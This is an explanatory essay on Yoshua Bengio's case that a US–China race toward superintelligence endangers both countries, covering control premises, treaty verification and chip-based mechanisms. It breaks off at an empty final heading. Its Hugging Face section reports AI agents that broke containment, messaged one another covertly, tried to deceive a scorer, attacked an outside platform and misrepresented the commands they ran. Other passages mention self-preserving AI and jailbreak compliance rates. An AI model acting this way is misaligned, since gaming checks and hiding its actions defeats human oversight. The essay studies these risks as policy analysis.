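# Yoshua Bengio's reply that an uncontrolled US–China AI race endangers everyone

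## The argument Bengio is answering, and how he came to answer it

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, argues that a race between the United States and China to build AI more capable than people endangers both countries, whichever finishes first, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems. He is answering the argument, widely supported in Washington and the AI industry, that if the United States slows AI development for safety's sake, China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks of going fast. This "race argument" still guides American policy in 2026. Bengio instead proposes international agreement, with ways for each side to check that the other is complying.

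Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies systems such as ChatGPT. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for this work. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec. He is also the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safe AI.

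Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system could keep a company's accounts, write its software and plan its laboratory work as well as the company's own specialists. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all such tasks, such as a system that could plan better than any general staff and outperform any team of biologists. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave the example of a system that concludes it must not be turned off if it is to achieve its goal, and so comes into conflict with the person trying to turn it off. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI, such as when someone with no training in biology uses it to design a pathogen.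 Concentration of power means that so few people, companies or states control the most capable AI that nobody can check them. An extreme case would be a government that had the only superintelligence and then stopped holding elections.

### The race argument

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
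3. Safety measures such as tests, licenses and pauses cost time, and so use up the American lead.
4. A Chinese lead in the most capable AI would be worse than the accidents and misuse that haste may bring.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow AI development for the sake of safety.

Someone could accept most of what safety researchers fear about AI and still make this argument, because it requires only the belief that Washington would handle the danger better than Beijing. The argument is stronger if a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made that case in July 2023, when he and Bengio testified at the same Senate hearing. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says that sound policy on the chip supply chain would give America "enough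 breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies without giving up its lead.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with him. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," the Associated Press reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC11, 2026). He said there could be guardrails but named none. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, similarly accepted "some safety measures" but called losing America's edge a national security threat. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI, as Seth (2026)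 reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

Democrats have made the argument too. In November 2025 Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. "We cannot allow China to leap ahead of us," Coons said in his office's announcement, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). His reasons were Chinese weapons and cyberattacks on American industry.

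Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), has made the bluntest official comparison of the two dangers. His department issued three memoranda on AI on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his memo telling commanders that the dangers of going too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, so Hegseth was conceding a safety problem but ranking it below the danger of delay. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also lists test and evaluation, which is part of safety work, among the barriers that his department now treats as "operational risks." Hegseth was talking about how fast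 the armed forces adopt AI, which is a narrower matter than whether companies should train superintelligence, but much the same reasoning applies to both.

The argument depends a good deal on how close China is, and the evidence politicians offer on this is odd. Coons and Cotton said that the United States had between 43 and 120 times China's computing power, and that a lack of computing power was the main thing holding China back. A country with forty times its rival's computing power could presumably accept some delay without losing its lead. If it cannot, because the rival does nearly as well with far fewer chips, then chips are a poor measure of the lead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the third witness at the 2023 hearing, had visited Chinese institutions working on AGI a month earlier. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Americans had "slightly overstated"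 the threat and that Chinese developers had mostly built copycat systems. That estimate is out of date, because DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have since released models that rivaled American ones. Russell also gave evidence that supports the other side and has held up better. He had sat on a panel in Tianjin for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and he thought state security was the primary customer for about 40 of them, so people have some basis for fearing how Beijing might use a lead.

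Washington is less united than these statements suggest. Coons himself warned on CNN in September 2026 that the country was running toward an AI crisis, according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with President Xi Jinping on guardrails for the most advanced models, as the Senate Commerce Committee reported in *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Bessent complained of "alarmism" in October but granted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He has also announced a dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence without promising to slow down, according to the full headline of The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

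The senators' request points to an unstated assumption in the five steps, that the United States would slow down alone. The race argument is strong against a one-sided American pause. If both countries slowed together, the United States could keep its lead, and the dispute would shift to whether either government could trust the other to slow down. Bengio challenges the assumption that the pause would be one-sided. He also challenges the claim that a Chinese lead is the worse danger, because a system that nobody can control is no safer if it is built in the United States.

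### How Bengio changed his mind

Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio did not think the matter urgent. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted on his website in June 2023, includes an objection he had once held himself, that guarding against machines nobody can yet describe is wasted effort, much as nobody could have written air safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He had expected superhuman intelligence in 20 to 100 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, led him to shorten that estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence.

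He was swayed by how the new systems had improved. They had gained their command of language largely through more data and computing power, with no great change of method. He still thought something was missing, chiefly in reasoning, but that small changes to the algorithms might close the gap in a few years. Digital machines also had an advantage over brains, because many computers can learn in parallel and exchange trillions of learned values, while people pass on what they know through language, at a few bits per second. Later in 2023, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for another Senate meeting, Bengio (2023) pointed out that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

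He acted on the new estimate quickly. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They were worried about a race between laboratories and said little about rivalry between countries. In May he signed a single-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reproduces the wording.

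Neither text contains much argument. The June document does, and in it Bengio broke the danger into four statements and asked readers to put their own probability on each, supposing that regulation stayed as it was:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
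- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating the two as independent. Someone who gave A, B and C each a 50 percent chance, and the defenses an 80 percent chance of holding, would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 percent. The result depends on the numbers that go in, so the formula does not prove that the risk is high. But for the risk to be negligible, at least one factor has to be very small, and Bengio did not see how anyone could be confident that any of them was.

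Bengio began both B and C with "someone on Earth", so the number of people with access to such a system matters a great deal. He estimated that cutting access by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall probability by almost as much. He also briefly mentioned rivalry, citing an arms race and competition that leads companies to skimp on safety as cases where, without coordination, each party's incentives work against the common good. He thought the safest path was to leave the most powerful systems to international organizations that serve no single company or country.

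### The Senate testimony of July 2023

On July 25, 2023, Bengio took these ideas to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He wrote in his testimony that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, and that governments could reduce the danger by acting on who has access to powerful systems, how well those systems are aligned, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world.

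Domestically, he wanted licenses for the companies and people who work with highly capable systems, and a register of every AI trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterward, so that independent auditors could check it. He asked for criminal penalties for building or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He also proposed strictly regulating or banning highly advanced AI trained by methods, such as reinforcement learning, that may give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety. He wanted governments to scrutinize AI more closely than they do drugs, transport or nuclear power. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, he roughly estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but warned that bad actors would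 ignore the rules.

Internationally, Bengio asked for a worldwide treaty and a United Nations agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would press countries that stayed out to join. Because he expected some dangerous systems to evade these controls, he also wanted a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries to work on countermeasures. The laboratories would ideally be non-profit and independent of governments, with multilateral oversight.

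Bengio's written testimony contains little about competition between countries and does not mention China by name. He wrote that shared oversight of the laboratories would help prevent an "AI arms race" among governments or corporations. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's view that decisions with such stakes "shouldn't be made unilaterally by whoever gets there first." He ended with an appeal to American pride, asking the United States to lead in protecting humanity as it already led in building AI. The testimony does not address what would happen if China declined to join, an obvious question for a senator worried about Beijing.

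At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI and whether some international body should bring rivals in. Bengio's reply, in the Senate Judiciary Committee record, distinguished basic safety rules from countermeasures. He said the rules had to cover every country, perhaps through the United Nations, because a rogue actor could otherwise move to wherever they were weakest, and because biological and digital viruses cross borders. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures, as the first interlocutor," he said. He wanted allies to work on countermeasures, starting perhaps with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and to keep some of that research classified. He wanted several allies involved in case one of them stopped being a democracy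 while it had power over a superhuman AI.

This was already a good part of his later position, but it had a difficulty that he did not address that day. Chinese officials could easily take secret AI laboratories run by America's closest intelligence partners for one more entrant in the race, whatever their charter said about defense. He had also not yet met the race argument on its own ground, by asking whether an American victory would in fact leave Americans safe. He turned to China more directly in later texts, while also working with Chinese scientists on the International AI Safety Report and in the International Dialogues on AI Safety:

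- July 2024: an essay in which he answers objections to taking AI safety seriously, including the fear of losing to China.
- October 2024: a paper on what AGI would mean for national and international security.
- September 2026: a speech at the United Nations.

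## Why Bengio says both sides lose an uncontrolled race

Bengio's reply to the race argument has three premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reliably.
2. Racing makes it likelier that someone will build one before anyone solves that problem.
3. A superintelligence outside human control would harm every country, including the one that built it.

If all three are true, winning the race is worth little to either country until someone solves the control problem. Bengio made this argument to people worried about China in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He agreed that democratic institutions protect human rights much better than autocratic ones do, and that AGI could help autocrats stay in power and perhaps even bring about an autocratic world government. The competition therefore presents a "tragic dilemma," he wrote.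 He added that the Chinese fear American AI too, which pushes Beijing to speed up its own research. But if people lose control of a superintelligence, "it won't matter what kind of political system one prefers. We all lose."

### The case for each premise

Bengio calls the first premise "a very simple and indisputable fact." Engineers design how a modern AI system learns rather than writing its behavior directly, and what it learns is too complex for them to inspect. They also have to put its limits into words, which inevitably leave gaps. Suppose a developer gives the system a goal G and safety instructions S. If the system cannot easily reach G while respecting S, it will tend to search for a reading of S that fits the wording but defeats the purpose, much as corporate lawyers do with regulations. Legislators can patch a law after finding a loophole, but Bengio doubts that people would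 get many chances to patch their instructions to a superintelligence. He does not think the problem is insoluble, and he wants a massive collective effort to solve it.

The second premise is that a race could push developers to neglect safety when they may have little time to work on it. Bengio wrote in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an October 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, that a rogue AI could emerge through carelessness "impelled by pressure from a military arms race, or a commercial equivalent." Time could be short because a system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies. Some experts think going from AGI to superintelligence would then take between a few months and a few years.

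People who want America to win mostly accept this premise. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper favoring a large American lead, warns that in a close race companies would feel more pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that between evenly matched rivals there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the two governments' position the "suicide region," in which both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. They disagree about the solution, with Anthropic wanting a lead so large that the race is no longer close and Bengio wanting the two sides to reach an agreement.

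For the third premise, Bengio argues that a superintelligence trying to preserve itself could copy itself onto poorly protected computers all over the world. "A rogue ASI would not respect any border," he wrote, so each government has a stake in the other's safety work. This reasoning holds for a system able to resist everyone, but smaller failures have particular victims and could leave one country in a better position than its rival.

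### Four threats, of which the race addresses one

The Aspen paper sets loss of control beside three other threats:

- Adversaries could use advanced AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- AI could damage democracy, for example through persuasion tailored to each voter. Bengio cited a study in which GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than humans once it had access to a person's Facebook page.
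- Whoever controls the first superintelligence could gain enough power to stop anyone else from building one, at home or abroad.
- People could lose control of the AI itself.

The race argument is about the first of these. Bengio warned that racing adversaries to AGI could greatly increase the other three. He is clearest about unchecked power, where he expects people to justify using superintelligence by their fear that an opponent would use it first. This gives him a second argument against racing, which would hold even if someone solved the control problem, because the owner of an obedient superintelligence would still answer to nobody.

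In that paper he called AGI "a race where everyone could lose." In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on September 23, 2026, he called it a race "where everyone loses." His premises support only the earlier wording, since a country might race and get lucky. He also now blamed the companies, saying that the race was "the product of choices" they had made themselves. The companies had told the public that they would slow down if they could, and he replied that they can, but that nobody should count on it.

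Bengio needed that last remark because companies can choose to race and still each be right that slowing down alone would leave them behind. Their choice to race therefore does not show that any one of them can safely stop, though it does suggest that they could stop together.

Bengio also told the Council that catastrophic misuse, "for example by terrorists," called for international cooperation. The United States and China share an interest in preventing such misuse, even if both doubt that AI will ever escape human control. Neither wants a terrorist group or a hostile third country to obtain AI that can design a pathogen, and each depends on the other's laboratories to keep such systems from being stolen.

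### What the Hugging Face attack shows

In June 2026 Bengio said in a Bloomberg interview that leading AI models were already crossing red lines with cyberattacks, lying and self-preserving behavior, according to the summary in *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026). At the UN he described a larger incident, without naming a company, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped containment to cheat on their assignments and had launched coordinated cyberattacks. His description fits the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating that attack. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

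OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents ended up on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers they had reached in the wrong way, so they tried to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat.

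This is very close to the case of G and S that Bengio described two years earlier. The agents with impossible tasks could not pass the test without breaking its rules, so they broke the rules. The attack also damaged one of the ways people supervise such systems. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another.

A leading company could not reliably control the systems it had in the summer of 2026. This is good evidence for the first premise, which is only that nobody has a dependable method of control. Anyone who claims to have a method for superintelligence must explain why developers could not control much weaker systems. The attack does not show that such a method is impossible, or that a superintelligence would turn on people. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and better isolation might have stopped them. The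 investigators also had to rely for much of their analysis on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her forecast concerns both ability and motive, and the agents in July had made little effort to hide from people.

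### Racing, slowing alone and slowing together

The three premises do not settle what Washington should do, because they leave open what China does in response. An example with invented numbers, which are not Bengio's, shows how much this matters. Let an American lead be worth 1 and a Chinese lead 0, and let losing control cost L on the same scale. If r is the chance that somebody in either country loses control, and w is the chance that the United States leads if nobody does, then a policy is worth

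(1 − r) × w − r × L.

| Policy | r | w | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.63 − 0.10L |
| Slowing alone | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.276 − 0.08L |
| Verified joint restraint | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.49 − 0.02L |

Slowing alone removes little of the danger here, because China carries on, and it gives up much of America's chance to lead. It beats racing only if L is more than 17.7, while joint restraint beats racing if L is more than 1.75. This means that slowing alone is better than racing only if a Chinese lead, compared with an American one, would be less than about 5 percent as bad as losing control. For joint restraint the threshold is about 36 percent, so a person can fear a Chinese lead a good deal and still prefer joint restraint to racing.

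The result is sensitive to cheating. If there were an even chance that China would secretly break the agreement, leaving the United States to slow down alone, L would have to exceed about 4.9. This is why Bengio's proposal depends heavily on verification. It also makes his argument a much better case for a joint slowdown than for a one-sided American pause.

### A speculative danger against a familiar one

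Bengio worried in 2024 that if AGI arrived before researchers had found safe methods, leaders would worry more about an adversary's supremacy, a danger familiar from centuries of war, than about loss of control, which would seem speculative. He answered that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. Bengio granted that such polls cannot decide policy alone, but 5 percent is far more than governments accept for risks in other fields.

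War with China is an old fear, but permanent Chinese domination through superintelligence would require a machine that nobody has built, and that machine would have to obey China. The education writer Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), accuses Amodei of overlooking this. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. The charge is a little unfair, because in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to "run the alignment risks." Amodei also argues there that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. These drones do not need superintelligence, and Bengio's three premises do not address a Chinese lead in weapons that their owners can control. An agreement confined to superintelligence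 would leave the two armed forces competing over such weapons.

### Spending a lead on safety

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued at greater length what Amodei had told the Senate, that a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, he wrote that developers might have to delay by six months at a critical moment to make sure their systems were safe, and that a country only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety." He called a safety treaty "fanciful." He argued that by the time both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good, and either could break out of a deal too easily.

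Amodei (2026) still held this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* while calling for a slowdown. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Bengio signed the letter asking for one, because researchers could learn little from the models of that time about how powerful systems go wrong. Now, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But as Bauschard reports the argument, democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable."

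Spending the lead is a serious rival to Bengio's proposal, partly because it does not require anyone to trust Beijing. If it cut r to 0.07 and left w at 0.7 in the invented example, it would beat flat-out racing whatever the value of L, and joint restraint would beat it only if L exceeded 3.2.

It does require a lead, however. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead and hoped that tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 12–24 months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. By Aschenbrenner's own standard, a lead of two to three months leaves almost no time to spare. He also thought that China could steal American models unless the laboratories became far more secure, and a theft would wipe out the lead at once.

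Trying to widen the lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, but Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. Both may be right, since a large American lead could make Beijing more eager to negotiate but less willing to accept terms that preserve that lead. Nothing would oblige the leading country to use its lead to improve safety, and competition among its own companies could discourage it from doing so.

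### Whether a democracy would be safer

Bengio's own writing contains another argument for an American win. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) wrote that authoritarian regimes are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI, because dictators lack checks and balances, act too confidently on one interpretation of events, and care more about keeping power than about risks to their people or to humanity. If he is right, the chance of losing control depends partly on which country leads. In the invented example, a careless Chinese leader could raise r for slowing alone from 0.08 to 0.10 or higher, and slowing alone would then be worse than racing, however bad losing control might be.

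Some evidence for this comes from the companies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, points out that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are mostly about misuse and are weaker evidence about whether anybody could control a superintelligence.

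In the same essay, Bengio wanted several democracies to share the work rather than one to win, because, as he had told the Senate that July, any one of them might not stay democratic. Being safer than Beijing is a low standard when the first premise is true of everyone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The advantage he sees in democracies comes from their checks and balances, but a race gives governments a reason to remove checks. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that one of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind an order that had required basic safety reporting from AI companies.

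### Whether China is racing at all

Some analysts doubt Bengio's picture of two powers driving each other on. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Joe Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are on different paths. American companies lead in the most advanced models and control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China may gain ground by spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl expects neither side to win outright and wants Washington to engage Beijing on the risks they share. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) goes further. It attributes the pursuit of superintelligence to Silicon Valley and describes Beijing's strategy as favoring long-term development.

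If this is right, it weakens the race argument more than it weakens Bengio's reply, because the United States would give up less by slowing down first. If slowing alone left w at 0.6 instead of 0.3 in the invented example, the threshold for L would fall from 17.7 to 3.9. American caution would then depend less on a treaty than Bengio's account suggests.

But Beijing's plans do not fully determine how Chinese AI develops. Kahl himself notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are catching up with the best American models. A government that is not seeking superintelligence today could also change its mind, and Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to make an extraordinary effort once it takes AGI seriously. Openly racing to build superintelligence would be one of the surest ways for the United States to persuade Beijing to take it seriously, and the two governments would probably find it easier to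 agree on limits before that happened.

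## What he proposes instead: agreements that can be checked and shared development

Joint restraint is better than racing only if each government can tell whether the other is keeping its word. In his July 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that a treaty can succeed only if the parties have a common interest in it and each can verify that the others comply. He thinks the common interest is avoiding human extinction, but governments will act on it only if they understand the risk.

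Verification is harder, because AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide. Satellite photos can show a missile silo, but they can't show whether a data center is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model, and the owner can switch from one to the other overnight. In his October 2024 paper on security, Bengio conceded that there was no reliable way yet to verify an AI treaty. He wanted governments to start developing a method early, because the work would take time and countries might refuse to sign a treaty that couldn't be verified.

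### The Baruch Plan

Bengio points to the Baruch Plan as a failure worth studying. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused. It wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it objected to the intrusive inspections and the loss of its veto.

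Bengio mentions the plan only in passing, describing it loosely as an American proposal to share nuclear weapons research with the Soviet Union. Its aim was to take the weapons out of national hands. He does not say why it failed, but the reason matters for his own proposal. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted those weapons gone before it let inspectors in. Washington and Beijing could easily reach the same deadlock. Better technology could make inspections less intrusive, but the two governments would still have to agree on who moves first.

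### Checking the chips

To get around the software problem, Bengio proposes checking the hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them, so governments could require those companies to build in controls called hardware-enabled mechanisms. These could report what a chip is doing or stop it from running any code that a jointly chosen authority had not approved.

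For a design, Bengio cites an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or "flexHEG" for short. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which sees all the data and instructions going in and out.
2. The second processor keeps "receipts" that record how much computation went into each result. Adding them up gives the total computation behind a finished model, without revealing the model itself.
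3. If the parties have agreed on a limit, the processor blocks any operation that would exceed it. It can also hold up training until the model has gone through a required safety test.
4. New rules arrive as software updates, which the processor accepts only if enough of the parties have signed them.
5. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

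The device would send nothing out without its owner's permission, and it could work without an internet connection. Petrie and colleagues estimated that encrypting the traffic between chips would take roughly 3 percent of a leading chip's computing power.

The fourth step raises a political problem. The chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Suppose five governments hold signing keys. If any three can approve an update, they can impose rules on the other two's data centers. If all five must sign, any one can hold up the updates that everyone's chips need. As a safeguard, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a basic set of rules that limits only how many chips can work together. But a country that fell out with the others would still lose the ability to train large models, and its generals would probably see the device as a way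 for foreign governments to shut down its chips.

The technology was not ready either. In August 2024 a team was building a demonstration model for less than $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to be fully secure. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues expected the full research to take several years and did not know how hard it would be for a government to break into the enclosure. A later report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), still said that early versions might have to compromise on security.

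### Six ways to catch a cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the owners of large data centers describe their work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that the same data centers are doing no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden one. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. The paper proposes six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks, so inspectors would not have to rely on one device.

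| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip really used | Work on older chips, or on chips whose security a government has broken | Some features exist but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic the taps cannot reach or decrypt | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
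| Power meters and other sensors, with sample re-runs of training | Large undeclared jobs and false training records | Small jobs within the margin of error, and cleverly faked records | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | A small, loyal and closely watched team | Close to ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a laboratory did | People who lie well | Close to ready |
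| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects, even without the other side's cooperation | Projects with good counterintelligence | Already in use |

With the sensor method, inspectors could check a training run without trusting the chips that did it. They would repeat random segments of the run on their own secure computers and see whether they got roughly the same result. They would then use power readings to check whether the data center had used much more electricity than the declared work needed.

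Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the chips turned out to be flawed, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' estimate.

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programs and interviews could each be working in less than a year. OpenAI credited 287 people for work on GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for work on Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many possible informants, though fewer as AI took over more of the research. These methods may not work equally well in both countries. Talking to foreign inspectors would probably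 be riskier for an engineer in China than for one in California, so Americans might doubt that silence from China meant compliance.

The six methods are also less independent than they look. Suppose each had an even chance of catching a violation. If they were fully independent, a violation would escape all six once in 64 attempts. But the three technical methods work best on chips that inspectors know about. If a government had stockpiled ordinary chips before the treaty, all three could fail together, leaving only informants, interviews and spies. A violation would then go undetected once in eight attempts. A treaty signed in the next year or two would depend heavily on informants, interviews and spies anyway, because Baker and colleagues thought a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

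### What chip controls would miss

Chip controls also become less effective as training becomes more efficient, because a violator then needs fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a trained model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate excludes training costs, which can rise even as running costs fall, since a company may spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

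How long a treaty would stay effective depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a stricter treaty than Bengio's, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unmonitored. If training became three times as efficient every year, an illustrative rate, an unmonitored run could in about four years achieve what a run at the 10^24 limit could achieve today. If efficiency improved 13-fold a year, that would take less than two years.

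Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That would be much harder to check, because a few people with good ideas leave little trace. Baker and colleagues have the more modest aim of monitoring the most advanced systems so that governments can prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. Bengio acknowledged that chip controls could fail if someone found a way to cut the cost of training by many orders of magnitude, but he thought such a discovery far from certain. Even without one, steady improvement would have the same effect within several years.

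Stolen models are a more immediate problem. Training a model takes thousands of chips, but a thief who has its weights, the learned values that make it work, can run or modify it with far fewer. Bengio accepts that chip controls are not enough unless laboratories also protect their weights, and he wants them to tighten cyber and physical security quickly. FlexHEG chips could help by encrypting weights so that only other approved chips could read them. But this does not help with models whose developers publish the weights. Epoch's estimate is more relevant to running models than to training them, because the less it costs to run a model of a given ability, the more a thief or a terrorist can do with a few chips.

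### Secrets and mistrust

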